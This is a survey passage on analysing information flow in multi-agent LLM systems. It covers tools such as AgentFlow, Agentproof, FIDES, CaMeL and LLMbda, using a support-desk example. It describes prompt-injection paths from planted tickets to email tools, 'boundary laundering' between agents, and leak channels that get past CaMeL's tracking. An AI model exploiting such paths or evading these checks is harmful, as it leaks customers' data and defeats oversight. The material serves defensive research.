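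This query returns a result even when a tool requires approval, because the tool is still reachable. The two-agent example therefore meets the conditions, although its email tool requires approval every time. Someone who wants only the cases without an approval step has to check whether the control-flow path contains a policy node.

The query answers the support desk's integrity question but not its question about leaks, because its sources are prompts and the customer records come from a tool. The same graph could answer the second question with a different query. Let *d* be the database tool. The query would look for

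*d* ⇝data *a* and (*a*, *c*) ∈ *E*arg, with *c* the email tool.

Mailer satisfies both conditions. Records receives the database's results and can pass them to Mailer through Planner or through the notes.

### AgentFlow on 5,399 programs

Wang and colleagues first compared AgentFlow with two open-source tools, Agentic Radar and Agent-Wiz, which also recover agents and workflows from source code. They ran all three on 60 programs, 20 from each of the three frameworks that all the tools support.

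| | AgentFlow | Agentic Radar | Agent-Wiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs analysed, of 60 | 59 | 31 | 60 |
| Agents found | 738 | 149 | 284 |
| Control-flow edges | 639 | 352 | 185 |
| Data-flow edges | 1,222 | None | None |
| Median edges per program | 28 | 2 | 0 |

These counts measure how much each tool recovers, and a tool could raise them by inventing edges. The lack of data-flow edges is a more important difference. Agentic Radar and Agent-Wiz mainly recover workflows that the developer wrote out explicitly, and neither found any memory stores. On the support desk, they could show that Planner may transfer work to Mailer, but they would miss the path through the notes.

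The main test covered 5,399 Python programs from GitHub. AgentFlow flagged prompt-to-tool risks in 238 of them (4.4%), with 4,357 findings in total, or about 18 per flagged program. In 129 of the 238, the tool at the end of the path could send something to the outside world, as Mailer's tool can.

The share of flagged programs varies a great deal between frameworks:

| Framework | Programs | Flagged | Share flagged | Data-flow constructs in AgentFlow's catalogue |
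|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | 3,823 | 133 | 3.5% | 3 |
| CrewAI | 947 | 10 | 1.1% | 4 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 442 | 63 | 14.3% | 12 |
| LlamaIndex | 146 | 27 | 18.5% | 7 |
| Semantic Kernel | 41 | 5 | 12.2% | 6 |

A low share could simply mean that AgentFlow detects less of what a framework's programs do, so it does not show that CrewAI programs are the safest. The two frameworks with the lowest shares are also the two for which AgentFlow recognises the fewest data-flow constructs. However, five frameworks are too few to establish a pattern, and their programs may differ in other ways.

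### How many of the findings were real

Two of the researchers read the source code behind 100 of AgentFlow's reports and judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities, a precision of 73%. They did not run the programs for this audit, so the 73 remain possible flows rather than confirmed ones.

In 25 of the 27 false alarms, AgentFlow correctly traced a path from the prompt to the tool but treated the tool as more dangerous than it was. In 13 cases the tool could read local files but not change or delete them, in seven it could only read from a database, and in five it was a restricted calculator that could not run arbitrary code. If the 73 real reports also had valid paths, as they should, 98 of the 100 paths were correct, which makes the graph much more reliable than the list of sensitive tools.

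Whether all 25 should count as false alarms depends on the analyst's concerns. The audit counted read-only tools as harmless because they cannot change anything. But the support desk's tool for querying the customer database is also read-only, and a planted ticket could start a leak by affecting which record the tool fetches. A company concerned with confidentiality might reasonably want to see 20 of the 27.

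To check for missed risks, the researchers also read the code of 100 agents that had privileged tools but no reports against them. Nine had a risk that AgentFlow had missed. Most misses came from code that did not follow the framework's usual forms, such as a developer's own wrapper around a system command or tools attached to an agent at run time. Some involved LangGraph's specific ways of binding state and tools.

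Combining the two samples gives 73 / (73 + 9), or 89%, but this figure does not measure recall because it depends on how many items the researchers chose to read from each group. If they had read 200 unreported agents and found misses at the same rate, they would have counted 18 misses, and the same calculation would have given 80%.

Estimating recall requires the number of reported findings and the number of unreported agents with privileged tools, as well as the rate of real risks in each group. About 73% of the 4,357 findings, or roughly 3,180, would be real. The number of missed risks depends on how many unreported agents with privileged tools are in the 5,399 programs, which is not known from the samples. With 1,000 such agents, about 90 would have a missed risk and recall would be around 97%, while with 30,000, about 2,700 would have one and recall would be around 54%.

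Even that calculation treats each missed agent as one missed finding. The samples use different units, because each report covers a prompt, an agent and a tool, so one agent can account for several reports. The audit does support the narrower claim that an agent with privileged tools and no reports still had roughly a one in eleven chance of having a risk that a careful reader could find.

### Checking the order of steps

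AgentFlow's query shows which text can reach a tool. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a workflow can get stuck or skip a required step. Its analyser, also called Agentproof, extracts a graph from programs written in four frameworks. The nodes are steps, such as a model call, a tool call, a routing decision or a human approval, and the edges are the permitted moves between them.

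Agentproof makes six basic checks:

- the start can reach every exit;
- every step that the start can reach leads to some exit;
- no step apart from an exit is a dead end;
- all edges out of a routing step are conditional;
- the workflow includes a human step;
- every tool step names its tools.

One example is an email program whose developer forgot to connect the drafting step to the sending step. Ordinary emails stop after the drafting step without an error, and a test would reveal the fault only if it used an ordinary email.

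In a stricter version of the check for human steps, the developer names some sensitive tools, and Agentproof deletes every human step from the graph. If no path from the start to those tools remains, then every such path in the original graph includes a human step. This is the same technique as removing Planner from the support desk.

However, Agentproof's graph has no nodes for shared stores. Suppose the company puts a human approval between Planner and Mailer. Every transfer to Mailer passes through a person, so the check succeeds. But Mailer still reads the notes after the approval, and the person who approved the job may not have seen what Intake wrote there. The company has shown that nobody can start Mailer without approval, but a ticket's text can still reach the email unreviewed.

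Agentproof also checks rules about order, such as one requiring human review after an email is drafted. It turns each rule into a small automaton, whose states record how far a sequence of steps has got towards breaking the rule. It then searches every reachable combination of workflow step and automaton state. A workflow with |*V*| steps and an automaton with |*Q*| states have at most |*V*| × |*Q*| combinations, so the search is fast. In one workflow, Agentproof found a missing review that ten random runs had not exposed.

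A clean result means only that the workflow has no violations as the automaton defines them. *Agentproof* defines a violation of the review rule as a second draft that appears before any review of the first, so a workflow that drafts one email and ends without a review would not violate the rule.

Xavier and colleagues prove that if Agentproof reports no violation of a rule, the rule holds on every path through the graph. The search includes paths that a routing step might never select, and they did not measure how many false alarms this causes. They tested Agentproof on 18 workflows they wrote themselves, some with deliberate faults. It found structural defects in five workflows and found that ten had no human step. They present these results as a test of the tool and say the results do not show how common such faults are.

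The proof also relies on the graph being correct. In LangGraph programs, Agentproof identifies a human step by looking for "human" in its name. It would miss a review step with a different name and raise a false alarm. Mistaking an automated step for human review would be worse, and by the rule as described, this would happen with a step called `humanize_reply`, in which a model makes an email sound friendlier.

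Some workflow checks assume that each model step does what its specification says. *Lean4Agent* (2026) describes a method that uses this assumption to verify whether earlier steps establish everything a later step needs. The method can find workflows that are wrong even when every agent follows its specification. An analysis of planted tickets has to assume that an agent may not follow its specification, since the attacker is trying to make it depart from its instructions.

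### Faults inside a single tool

A path from a ticket to a database tool does more harm if the tool is badly written. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents an analyser that searches tool code for untrusted input that reaches a dangerous operation. It also looks for user text pasted into system prompts, exposed passwords, and risky settings for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools.

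Agent Audit follows data only within a single function. If Records' database tool inserted the model's text directly into a query, Agent Audit could flag the tool, but it could not show that the text came from a ticket through Intake and Planner, because that path crosses several agents. AgentFlow has the opposite limitation because its graph treats a tool as a single node and does not examine the code inside.

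On a benchmark built by Zhang and colleagues, Agent Audit found 40 of 42 known vulnerabilities (95% recall) and raised six false alarms (87% precision). Two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 respectively and raised no false alarms. Recall can be computed here because Zhang and colleagues listed every vulnerability in advance. However, they also wrote Agent Audit and chose the benchmark's 22 samples, so the results may not reflect how well it works on programs developers write in practice.

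Agent Audit did worse in a comparison run by the makers of a competing tool. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Agent Audit's findings on Langflow, a popular program for building agents, led to no validated vulnerabilities, while two tools that also run the program found three and 11. One program is weak evidence, and a static finding that nobody managed to trigger may still be real, but the gap between this result and the benchmark result is large.

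### Two customers' data in one place

The flows described so far are between agents, but the support desk's worst leak would be between customers, with one customer's order ending up in another customer's email. A graph of agents does not distinguish this leak from an email sent to the right customer, because Records sends data to Mailer in both cases.

Sen and Liu (2026), in *Detecting Data Leaks in Multi-User LLM Apps via Automated User-Scoped Taint Analysis*, add the missing information by tagging each piece of data with its user. Their paper appeared at SOAP, a workshop on program analysis. The analysis follows tagged data through the program's variables and stored objects. Let *T*ᵤ(*p*) be the set of objects tagged with user *u* that a reference *p* can reach. The analysis flags *p* if, for two different users *A* and *B*,

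*T*_A(*p*) ≠ ∅ and *T*_B(*p*) ≠ ∅.

One example is a calendar assistant written for one person and then installed on a shared server. User A asks about the first event of the day, and the program caches the answer under the text of the question. When User B asks the same question, the program returns A's answer. No attacker is involved, and every part works as its developer intended.

The analysis would also flag the support desk's notes store, since notes about many customers reach it. This doesn't prove a leak, because the analysis would flag the store even if each customer's notes had their own key and Mailer could open only the right ones. Sen and Liu acknowledge that their analysis over-approximates because it ignores access controls that apply at run time. They also assume that everything a model outputs depends on all of its input, which avoids missing flows through the model but adds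 false alarms.

The method is at an early stage. Sen and Liu tested it on one small Rust program, where it flagged exactly the three shared objects they had identified in advance. They listed each user's data by hand for this test but plan to automate that step.

Their sample code also shows a difficulty with shared stores. The two users connect to a Redis cache, a fast data store, through ports 6379 and 6380. The paper treats both connections as leading to one server, but different ports would normally mean separate servers with separate data. Whether the users share a cache therefore depends on the machine's setup, which the source code may not show. For the test, Sen and Liu replaced Redis with a cache in the program's own memory, which both users shared.

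### Loops that may never end

The support desk's graph also contains a loop, because Planner and Records may transfer work to each other. Normally Planner asks a question, Records answers it, and the job continues. But if Records kept replying that an order number was invalid and Planner kept asking again, the loop could run indefinitely, and the cost would keep growing.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, an analyser that looks for such loops. Several of its developers also worked on AgentFlow. IAL-Scan finds groups of nodes in which every node can reach every other, as Planner and Records can. It discards a group unless repeating it would cost money or make some stored text keep growing, then checks whether an effective limit applies to those that remain.

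The limit has to apply to the loop itself. A cap on how many steps Records may take per call would not restrict how many times Planner calls it. IAL-Scan also does not accept the model's own decision to stop as a limit, because the model might never make it. For example, an assistant that NVIDIA published as a template for developers had a retry loop with no maximum number of attempts. Whenever the model returned an empty answer, the code added a request for a proper one to the conversation and tried again.

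Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 agent projects. The static analysis produced 340 candidates, a language model narrowed these to 74, and human reviewers judged 68 of the 74 to be real faults, a precision of 92%. When the researchers switched off the part of the analysis that uses knowledge of the frameworks, the tool produced 910 candidates but found only 61 of the 68 faults.

The 92% precision is for the whole process, including the language model's filtering. Of the static analysis's 340 candidates, 68 were known faults, or 20%. Its true precision may be higher, because the model may have discarded other real faults in the first run before reviewers could see them. In two further runs on the same candidates, the model selected only 64 and 60 of the 68 known faults.

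The six false alarms resembled AgentFlow's. Each involved a real loop, but the reviewers found a limit on it that the analyser had missed, such as a framework's default of three iterations. In both studies, the analysis usually traced the path correctly, and its errors were more often about what a step on that path did.

To look for faults that IAL-Scan had missed, the researchers gave the same task to a coding agent and to a language model used directly, then reviewed the 239 places that only those two had flagged. Seven were real faults. This does not give a recall figure either, because the reviewers would not have seen a loop that all three methods missed.

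## Why language-model agents produce so many possible flows, and how to narrow them

Sen and Liu assumed that everything a model writes depends on everything in its context. Any sound analysis of a language-model agent has to assume the same. One sensitive record can therefore cause most of a system to be labeled as sensitive. Much recent research on agent security is about removing such labels without missing real flows.

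### What a model call does to labels

In ordinary code, an analyser can often tell that a function ignores one of its inputs. If a function receives a customer's name and order number but its code uses only the number, a label on the name need not pass to the result. A language model has no such code to inspect. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that program analyses either drop every flow through a model call or assume that every input reaches the output. Dropping them all would miss the real flows through the call, so a sound analysis has to keep them all.

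The design of language models makes it hard to rule out possible flows. A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, produces text one fragment (token) at a time. For each new token, it combines information from earlier positions in the context using attention weights. The formula for these weights gives every position it covers a value above zero. Xu and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, information can pass from one position to a later one only through attention, so zero weight along every route would rule out a flow. But they also prove that text that receives very little attention can still decide the output, so a small weight does not rule out a flow.

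*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes label propagation through language models as an open problem and falls back on Denning's join, which gives the output the labels of everything in the context. This rule is usually right for a single call. Xu and colleagues examined model calls in 2,103 families of open-source projects and found that only 12–14% of the inputs inserted into prompts never reached the output. But the errors build up over successive calls. If each call independently had an 87% chance of passing information on, about half of the flagged five-call chains would be false alarms. Real calls are not independent, so this is only a rough estimate. The share of unused text may also be higher for agents. Developers choose each prompt input for a purpose, but an agent's context also holds old messages and tool results that may be irrelevant to the current step.

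An agent's memory makes labels accumulate. The model receives the whole conversation so far at every step, so a sound analysis has to flag a possible flow from each step to every later one, which gives 190 possible flows for an agent that takes 20 steps. Once a restrictive label enters the conversation, it applies to everything the agent writes afterwards. A shared store can then carry the label into other conversations and later jobs.

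### One record at the support desk

Suppose the support desk labels its customer records "secret". The late-parcel job then spreads the label as follows:

| Step | Newly labelled |
|---|---|
| Records reads the order from the database | Records |
| Records tells Planner that the parcel is at a depot | Planner |
| Records adds a line to the notes | Notes store |
| Planner passes the job to Mailer, which reads the notes | Mailer |

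Only Intake stays clear, and only as long as the analysis leaves out customers' replies.

In the next job, another customer asks when the office opens. Answering doesn't require a customer record, but Planner's conversation and the notes store still carry the label from the previous job, so the new email carries it too. If the company forbids secret data in outgoing email, Mailer can't send anything after the first database lookup.

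More detailed labels help less than one might hope. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe labels that list who may read a piece of data. When a model combines two pieces, only people on both lists may read the result. If customer A's order has the readers {A, staff} and customer B's has {B, staff}, then anything written with both in context has the readers

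{A, staff} ∩ {B, staff} = {staff}.

After handling two customers, Mailer may write only to staff. *APPA* (2026), which uses similar labels, points out that a label drawn from a finite set can tighten only a limited number of times before it stops changing. At the support desk, the label stops changing after the second customer, but by then the desk can no longer answer its customers.

The company could redesign the system to start a new conversation for each ticket, which would clear Planner's label but not the label on the notes. It could also keep separate notes for each customer.

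### The Wisconsin simulation

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, used a simulator to study this question in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, without running any language model. The simulator treats agents as points in a graph and spreads labels between them by fixed rules, so the results follow from those rules and still need checking on real agents.

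The simulator makes four assumptions:

- any tool call can introduce a label;
- labels travel with a tool's output to the calls that need it, and with any message that an agent passes along for others;
- an agent that receives a more sensitive label takes on that label;
- agents remember, so they keep the label for the rest of the task.

The simulator uses only two labels, high and low sensitivity, and nothing in it can remove a label. All links between agents work in both directions.

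A task is a random set of tool calls, some of which need the output of others. Most experiments used 1,000 tasks of 20 calls each, with roughly as many dependencies as calls. Each call belongs to one agent. The simulator runs the calls in an order that respects the dependencies, and sends each output by the shortest route to the agent that needs it. Because the order affects which labels spread, the researchers sampled up to 10,000 orders per task.

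They measured the harm from labels as utility loss. For a task *τ* and a graph of agents *G*,

*L*(*τ*, *G*) = (number of high-sensitivity tool calls) / (total number of tool calls).

A call counts as high-sensitivity if it introduces the high label or runs under it. The simulator never blocks calls, so this measure is a stand-in for the usefulness a system could lose if a security policy blocked them.

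Some of the loss comes from the task itself. To separate it out, Gregory and colleagues built a baseline graph for each task, *G*min, which directly links every pair of agents where one needs the other's output and has no other links. The excess loss is then

*L*excess(*τ*, *G*) = *L*(*τ*, *G*) − *L*(*τ*, *G*min).

Suppose the late-parcel job takes four tool calls: Intake reads the ticket, Records queries the database, Planner looks up the depot's opening hours, and Mailer sends the reply. Only the database query introduces the high label. Records' answer passes through Planner, so if Planner does its lookup after receiving it, three of the four calls are high-sensitivity and the loss is 75%. In the baseline graph, Records sends its answer straight to Mailer, so Planner's lookup is not high-sensitivity and the loss is 50%. The excess loss is 25 percentage points. The calculation leaves out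 the notes store because the simulator has no shared stores.

The researchers compared the baseline with nine other arrangements. Four were standard designs and five were random graphs, in which each possible link had a probability between 0.1 and 0.5 of being included. They redrew the random graphs until all the agents were connected. The table shows the standard designs with five tool-using agents and four sensitive calls out of 20.

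| Arrangement | Description | Links | Approximate excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh | Every pair of agents linked | 10 | 0 points |
| Ring | Each agent linked to two neighbours | 5 | 3 points |
| Hierarchy | Two managers under a supervisor | 7 | 4 points |
| Star | All agents linked to one orchestrator | 5 | 5 points |

Across the nine arrangements, utility loss fell as density, the share of possible links that exist, increased. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was −0.96, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Loss rose with the average distance between agents, with a correlation of 0.87 when half the calls were sensitive. Both results follow from the rules, because messages in a sparse graph pass through agents that have no use for them, and those agents pick up the labels.

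Gregory and colleagues tested only nine arrangements and drew each random graph once. By chance, the graph drawn with a link probability of 0.3 had 70% of the possible links, while the one drawn with a probability of 0.5 had 50%. They suggest a random graph with a link probability of 0.3 as a compromise because it needs, on average, 70% fewer links than a mesh, but the five-agent graph they drew at that setting had only 30% fewer.

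The correlation also does not mean that adding links shortens a list of possible flows. It describes labels picked up during simulated runs, where an unused link adds no labels, while a static analysis counts every path that the links permit. Two-way links connect all the agents in each of the nine arrangements, so every agent can affect every other. A static analysis would flag the same 20 ordered pairs among the five tool-using agents in a ring as in a mesh, but the mesh would have more routes to check.

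Increasing the number of agents from 5 to 20, with ten sensitive calls per task, also reduced the loss, because each agent's separate context helps to contain labels. But the researchers treat the number of links between agents as a measure of how much a company has to monitor, and in a mesh that number grows from 10 to 190.

Assigning the sensitive calls to a few agents, rather than spreading them at random, reduced the loss further in every arrangement. It helped the baseline most, so the excess loss over the baseline grew in arrangements that pass messages through intermediaries. The support desk already restricts sensitive calls in this way, since only Records can query the customer database.

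Even the baseline graph had substantial losses, so better connections can reduce losses only so far in this model. A call that needs sensitive output inherits that output's label, no matter how directly the output arrives. In the late-parcel example, no rearrangement of links can bring the loss below 50%, because the reply depends on the customer's order. Gregory and colleagues conclude that agent systems also need ways to remove labels.

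### Hiding data behind variables

Some methods change how a system works so that fewer flows are possible, which lets a static analyser remove edges from its graph. Others estimate which inputs mattered in a particular model call. Such an estimate can justify relaxing a label during one run, but the flow must stay on the static list because the next run may depend on different inputs.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, can hide a tool's output from the model. If the output has a more restrictive label than the conversation, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and ordinary code replaces it with the data. The data reaches the tool without entering the conversation, so the conversation keeps its label.

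This lets an analysis treat the parts of a tool call separately. For a tool that sends messages, Costa and colleagues suggest requiring a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the body. At the support desk, a ticket could then affect the email's text but not its recipient, provided the address comes from the customer's account. Without the variables, the analysis would flag a flow from the ticket to the whole email.

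Hiding data works best when the agent can choose its steps without seeing it. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response would solve it whatever the data contained. Forwarding a ticket to a colleague is data independent, but sending angry customers to a senior colleague's queue is not, because choosing the queue requires reading the complaint. For tasks that depend on the data, FIDES can query a separate model, which has no tools, about the hidden text and restrict the form of the answer.

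FIDES preserves soundness only partly, because it guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers data that the system copies or transforms but not implicit flows, such as the routing of angry customers to the senior queue. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker guarantee because full noninterference would essentially forbid an agent from making any publicly visible tool call after one that might have read a secret. An analyst who uses FIDES to shorten the list of possible flows should therefore keep the implicit ones.

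The guarantee also depends on correct labels for each tool's data. *APPA* records tools that nobody has labelled yet as unresolved sources. Its checks are conservative, so a check that passes while a label is missing will also pass once someone supplies it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of office-style tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. With policies enforced, it also completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. These models are old, but the comparison shows that careful labelling can make a secured agent more useful, because fewer of its actions get blocked.

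*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL, a related system, separates planning from reading untrusted data. One model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted data, and writes a short Python program that specifies which tools to call. Another model, with no access to tools, processes the untrusted data when the program needs it. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs but can't add a step to the program, a property called control-flow integrity. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and can check a security policy before each tool call.

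CaMeL's tracking of values has gaps. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, show that it raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs, so a version of Fenton's program can leak a secret undetected. They also found that CaMeL runs inside an untracked retry loop. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time. An analysis that relies on CaMeL can rule out new steps planted by untrusted data in a single agent, but it should not rule out every leak of secrets.

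### When one protected agent calls another

Protecting each agent separately does not protect the whole system. Suppose all the support desk's agents run CaMeL, and Planner calls Mailer as a tool. Planner's program can insert a summary of the ticket into its message to Mailer without showing it to Planner's planning model. But Mailer treats the message as a request from its user, so its planning model reads the summary as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another.

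They prove that the problem is general for systems in which agents call one another as tools in a hierarchy. If such a system has at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, it lacks control-flow integrity as a whole, even when every agent has it. The proof assumes that the agents can use one tool's result in a call to another. An agent that receives untrusted data can put it into an instruction to an agent below it, or return it to the agent above, which can put it into its next instruction.

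Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into instructions and variables. The interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instructions, and the variables' contents are hidden from the receiving agent's planning model. The variables keep their record of where the data came from, so the receiving agent can apply the same security policies. A static analyser could then drop the edge from the ticket to Mailer's instructions while keeping the edge from the ticket to the email's text. The analysis would still be sound for control flow, although untrusted data can still determine which of the programs' existing branches run.

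Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the method with five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no protection, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate protection used boundary laundering. However, two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for most of the improvement. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any protection, so the benchmark can't show a benefit for that model. The researchers ran all the tests without security policies, so the results cover hijacked actions but not leaks of labelled data.

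The protection makes agents less capable. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, running CaMeL in each agent reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

### Fixing the permitted calls in advance

Before each task begins, a company can also decide which agents may call which others. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes Controlvalve, a defence in which a language model uses only trusted information to draw up a graph of permitted calls and write rules for each edge. During the task, ordinary code checks every call against the graph, and a language model then judges whether the call follows the rules for that edge.

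The resulting graph can be much smaller than the one in the program's code. For a question about opening hours, it could leave out Records, and with it the customer database. A static analyser can safely use the smaller graph if every call goes through the check, because calls outside the graph then can't happen. The analysis is therefore still sound for the order of calls, but not for their contents, because the language model that judges the contents can make mistakes. The check also doesn't deal with data that an earlier job may have left in the notes store.

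The defence's main weakness is that a language model generates the graph. If the graph permits an unwanted call, that call stays permitted for the whole task. The analysis would still be sound, because its list of possible flows would include the call, but the defence would not stop it.

*SPA* fixes more than the calls. It has the agent write a complete plan, then checks the labels on every step before running any of them. For a step *s* that uses variables *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the check computes

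label(*s*) = *pc* ⊕ label(*x*₁) ⊕ … ⊕ label(*x*ₙ),

where *pc* is the label of the circumstances in which the step runs. Including *pc* accounts for implicit flows. A tool call is allowed only if its label satisfies the tool's policy.

This is static analysis of a single request. It raises fewer false alarms than an analysis of the whole program, because the plan leaves out everything the request does not need. It also accounts for stored data, since variables keep their labels from earlier queries. Like any static analysis, it can still miss channels outside its model.

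### Keeping only the labels that mattered

If a model would have written much the same answer without a restricted document, the system can leave the document out. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, turn this idea into a procedure:

1. Run the model on the full context *C* to get an answer *y*.
2. For each less restrictive label *L*′, form the smaller context *C*|*L*′, which contains only the documents allowed under that label.
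3. Measure how well the model predicts *y* from the smaller context, and accept the label if the score falls by no more than a chosen tolerance *λ*.
4. Run the model again on an accepted smaller context, and return the new answer with the new label.

The score is negative perplexity, where perplexity measures how surprising a text is to the model. The test for accepting a label is therefore

perplexity(*y* | *C*|*L*′) − perplexity(*y* | *C*) ≤ *λ*.

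Suppose Planner's context contains a ticket and the company's delivery policy, and the model writes that parcels can take five working days. The answer might have a perplexity of 1.3 with both documents and 1.4 with the policy alone. With a tolerance of 0.2, the system would drop the ticket, run the model again on the policy alone, and treat the new answer as trusted.

The second run is essential because relabelling the original answer would be unsafe. The ticket was in the context for that answer and could have shaped its wording. The new answer comes only from the smaller context, so the dropped ticket can't have supplied any of its text, whatever the value of *λ*. A poor choice of *λ* would mainly make the answer worse.

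One small implicit flow remains. The system uses the full context to decide which documents to drop, so an observer who can see which label it chose learns something about the ticket. Otherwise, soundness still holds for the text of the answer in that run, assuming the original labels were right. The static list stays the same length, because the model might need a different ticket to produce its answer.

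Siddiqui and colleagues tested their method on agent conversations against a baseline that asked the model itself to predict the right label. Their method produced a more permissive label than this baseline in more than 85% of cases. That does not mean it removed 85% of the labels that a conservative analysis would apply, because the baseline was not such an analysis. On all three of their datasets, the method found exactly the right label in at least 75% of cases.

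### Bounding influence numerically

Geometric Information Flow (GIF) replaces the question of whether an input can affect the output with a measure of how much it does. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, start from the list of numbers, called an embedding, with which a model represents each token. They add small random changes *U* to the embeddings of one passage and ask how much the next token *Y* reveals about those changes. The answer is the mutual information

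*I*(*U*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *U*),

where *H* measures uncertainty in bits. If the changes have no effect on the next token, knowing them does not reduce the uncertainty and the flow is zero.

Calculating this exactly would take too long for a large model, so GIF uses an approximation. A matrix *M* records how strongly small changes to the passage move the probabilities of the next token. For changes of size *τ*, the measure is

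GIF = ½ log det(*I* + *τM*),

where *I* is now the identity matrix. In one example, a job applicant's CV contains a planted instruction to recommend the applicant at a high salary. The planted passage had a flow of 82 bits into the recommendation, compared with 27 for the employer's own instructions and 16 for the rest of the context.

Štorek and colleagues prove that GIF does not underestimate the true flow, apart from an error that becomes negligible as the changes to the prompt shrink. They call this local soundness. It is much weaker than soundness in static analysis because it covers only tiny changes around one fixed prompt. Replacing a calm ticket with an angry one is a large change, and the theorem does not bound its effect.

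The measure can also be close to zero when an input fully determines the answer. It depends on how easily the probabilities of different tokens move, and they hardly move when the model is almost certain. If the model is choosing between "yes" and "no", the relevant term is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of "yes". This term is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. A ticket that makes the model certain of its decision can therefore get a low score because its influence was so strong. Xu and colleagues found that such confidence is common. For one in five outputs of the model Qwen3-8B, less than 1% of the probability went to other tokens.

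Štorek and colleagues report that GIF still found planted instructions and privacy leaks with almost perfect recall on three benchmarks. Scores from a small model also often identified the important flows in a much larger one. GIF is therefore useful for deciding which flagged flows to examine first, but a low score is not enough reason to remove a flow from the list.

Any such method will miss some real flows, and Sightline, the tool that Xu and colleagues built, is designed to limit how many. It learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate that the model used an input, then sets its threshold to miss about 1% of real flows. At that setting, it removed 44–66% of the false ones. Suppose 870 of 1,000 inputs reach the output. Flagging all 1,000 gives a precision of 87%. If the tool removes half of the 130 false flows and misses nine real ones, precision rises to 93%.

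This gives up soundness in exchange for a known error rate, and the rate holds only if new calls resemble the examples used to set the threshold. An attacker has a strong incentive to write a ticket unlike those examples. Misses can also add up along a chain of calls. If they were independent, information that really passed through ten model calls would have about a 10% chance of losing its label along the way.

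### Declassification

Declassification deliberately permits a real flow, whereas the methods above try to show that a flow is absent or unimportant. The support desk has to declassify data to answer anyone, because telling a customer where a parcel is sends part of a secret record outside the company. The equivalent step for integrity is endorsement, which lets untrusted data affect a trusted action. A declassified flow is still real, so the analysis stays sound only if it keeps the flow on the list and marks it as authorised.

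FIDES can base the decision on how much information an answer can carry. The separate model that reads hidden data may have to answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no or one of several named options, and FIDES adds this form to the label. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among eight queues at most three, while free text has no such limit. A policy could therefore allow a ticket to determine whether a job goes to the senior queue but not to supply instructions.

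Such limits apply to each answer, so the company also has to count the answers. A six-digit order number contains about 20 bits, so 20 yes-or-no questions are enough to reveal it. Garby and colleagues add that this kind of relaxation is hard to audit, because someone looking at a run can't tell an intended release from a leak of the same form. They also note that the evaluation of FIDES did not use the feature.

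Another option is to ask the data's owner. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes *FLOWSEAL*, a system that does this only when it finds that the owner has a real decision to make. It labels every summary or paraphrase with the combined restrictions of the records it draws on. These conservative labels are too broad to enforce directly, but they identify the records that a checker must compare with the text before the agent releases it. The comparison helps catch leaks that share no words with the original. The result is only as reliable as the checker, which can approve text that it should have stopped.

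### What LLMbda proves

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, so that its security can be proved. They built it around a few operations on conversations. A program can send a message to a model, receive a reply, clear the conversation, or make a temporary copy (a fork) and discard it later. Every value has a label, and the conversation's label is the join of the labels on all the messages sent.

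These operations let a developer keep labels apart without a fixed division between planning and reading. Planner could fork the conversation, show the model the ticket in the fork, and ask whether the customer is angry. The answer keeps the label "untrusted". When the fork ends, the main conversation returns to its earlier state and label, so Planner can continue work that does not depend on the ticket.

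The main theorem is that every program in LLMbda, including agents that have a model write code and then run it, satisfies a probabilistic form of noninterference. The theorem is termination-insensitive, so it allows a program to reveal information by whether it finishes.

LLMbda has an explicit command, `endorse`, for treating untrusted data as trusted, so a reviewer can find every use of it by searching the program. Garby and colleagues also prove that endorsing data does not weaken the protection of secrets. They checked all the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The theorems are about the actual software that runs the agents, which leaves less room for a mismatch between the proofs and the working system.

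The guarantee applies to programs written in LLMbda, so the Python programs that AgentFlow analyses would have to be rewritten to benefit from it. It also assumes that each reply from the language model depends only on the current conversation. If a hosted model retained information between conversations, clearing or discarding a conversation would not remove its influence.

The theorem ensures that the labels account for every flow within the model, but it doesn't make them more precise. A reply still carries the labels of everything in its conversation, whether or not the language model used it. Developers have to limit label creep themselves by deciding what to put in each fork and what to endorse.

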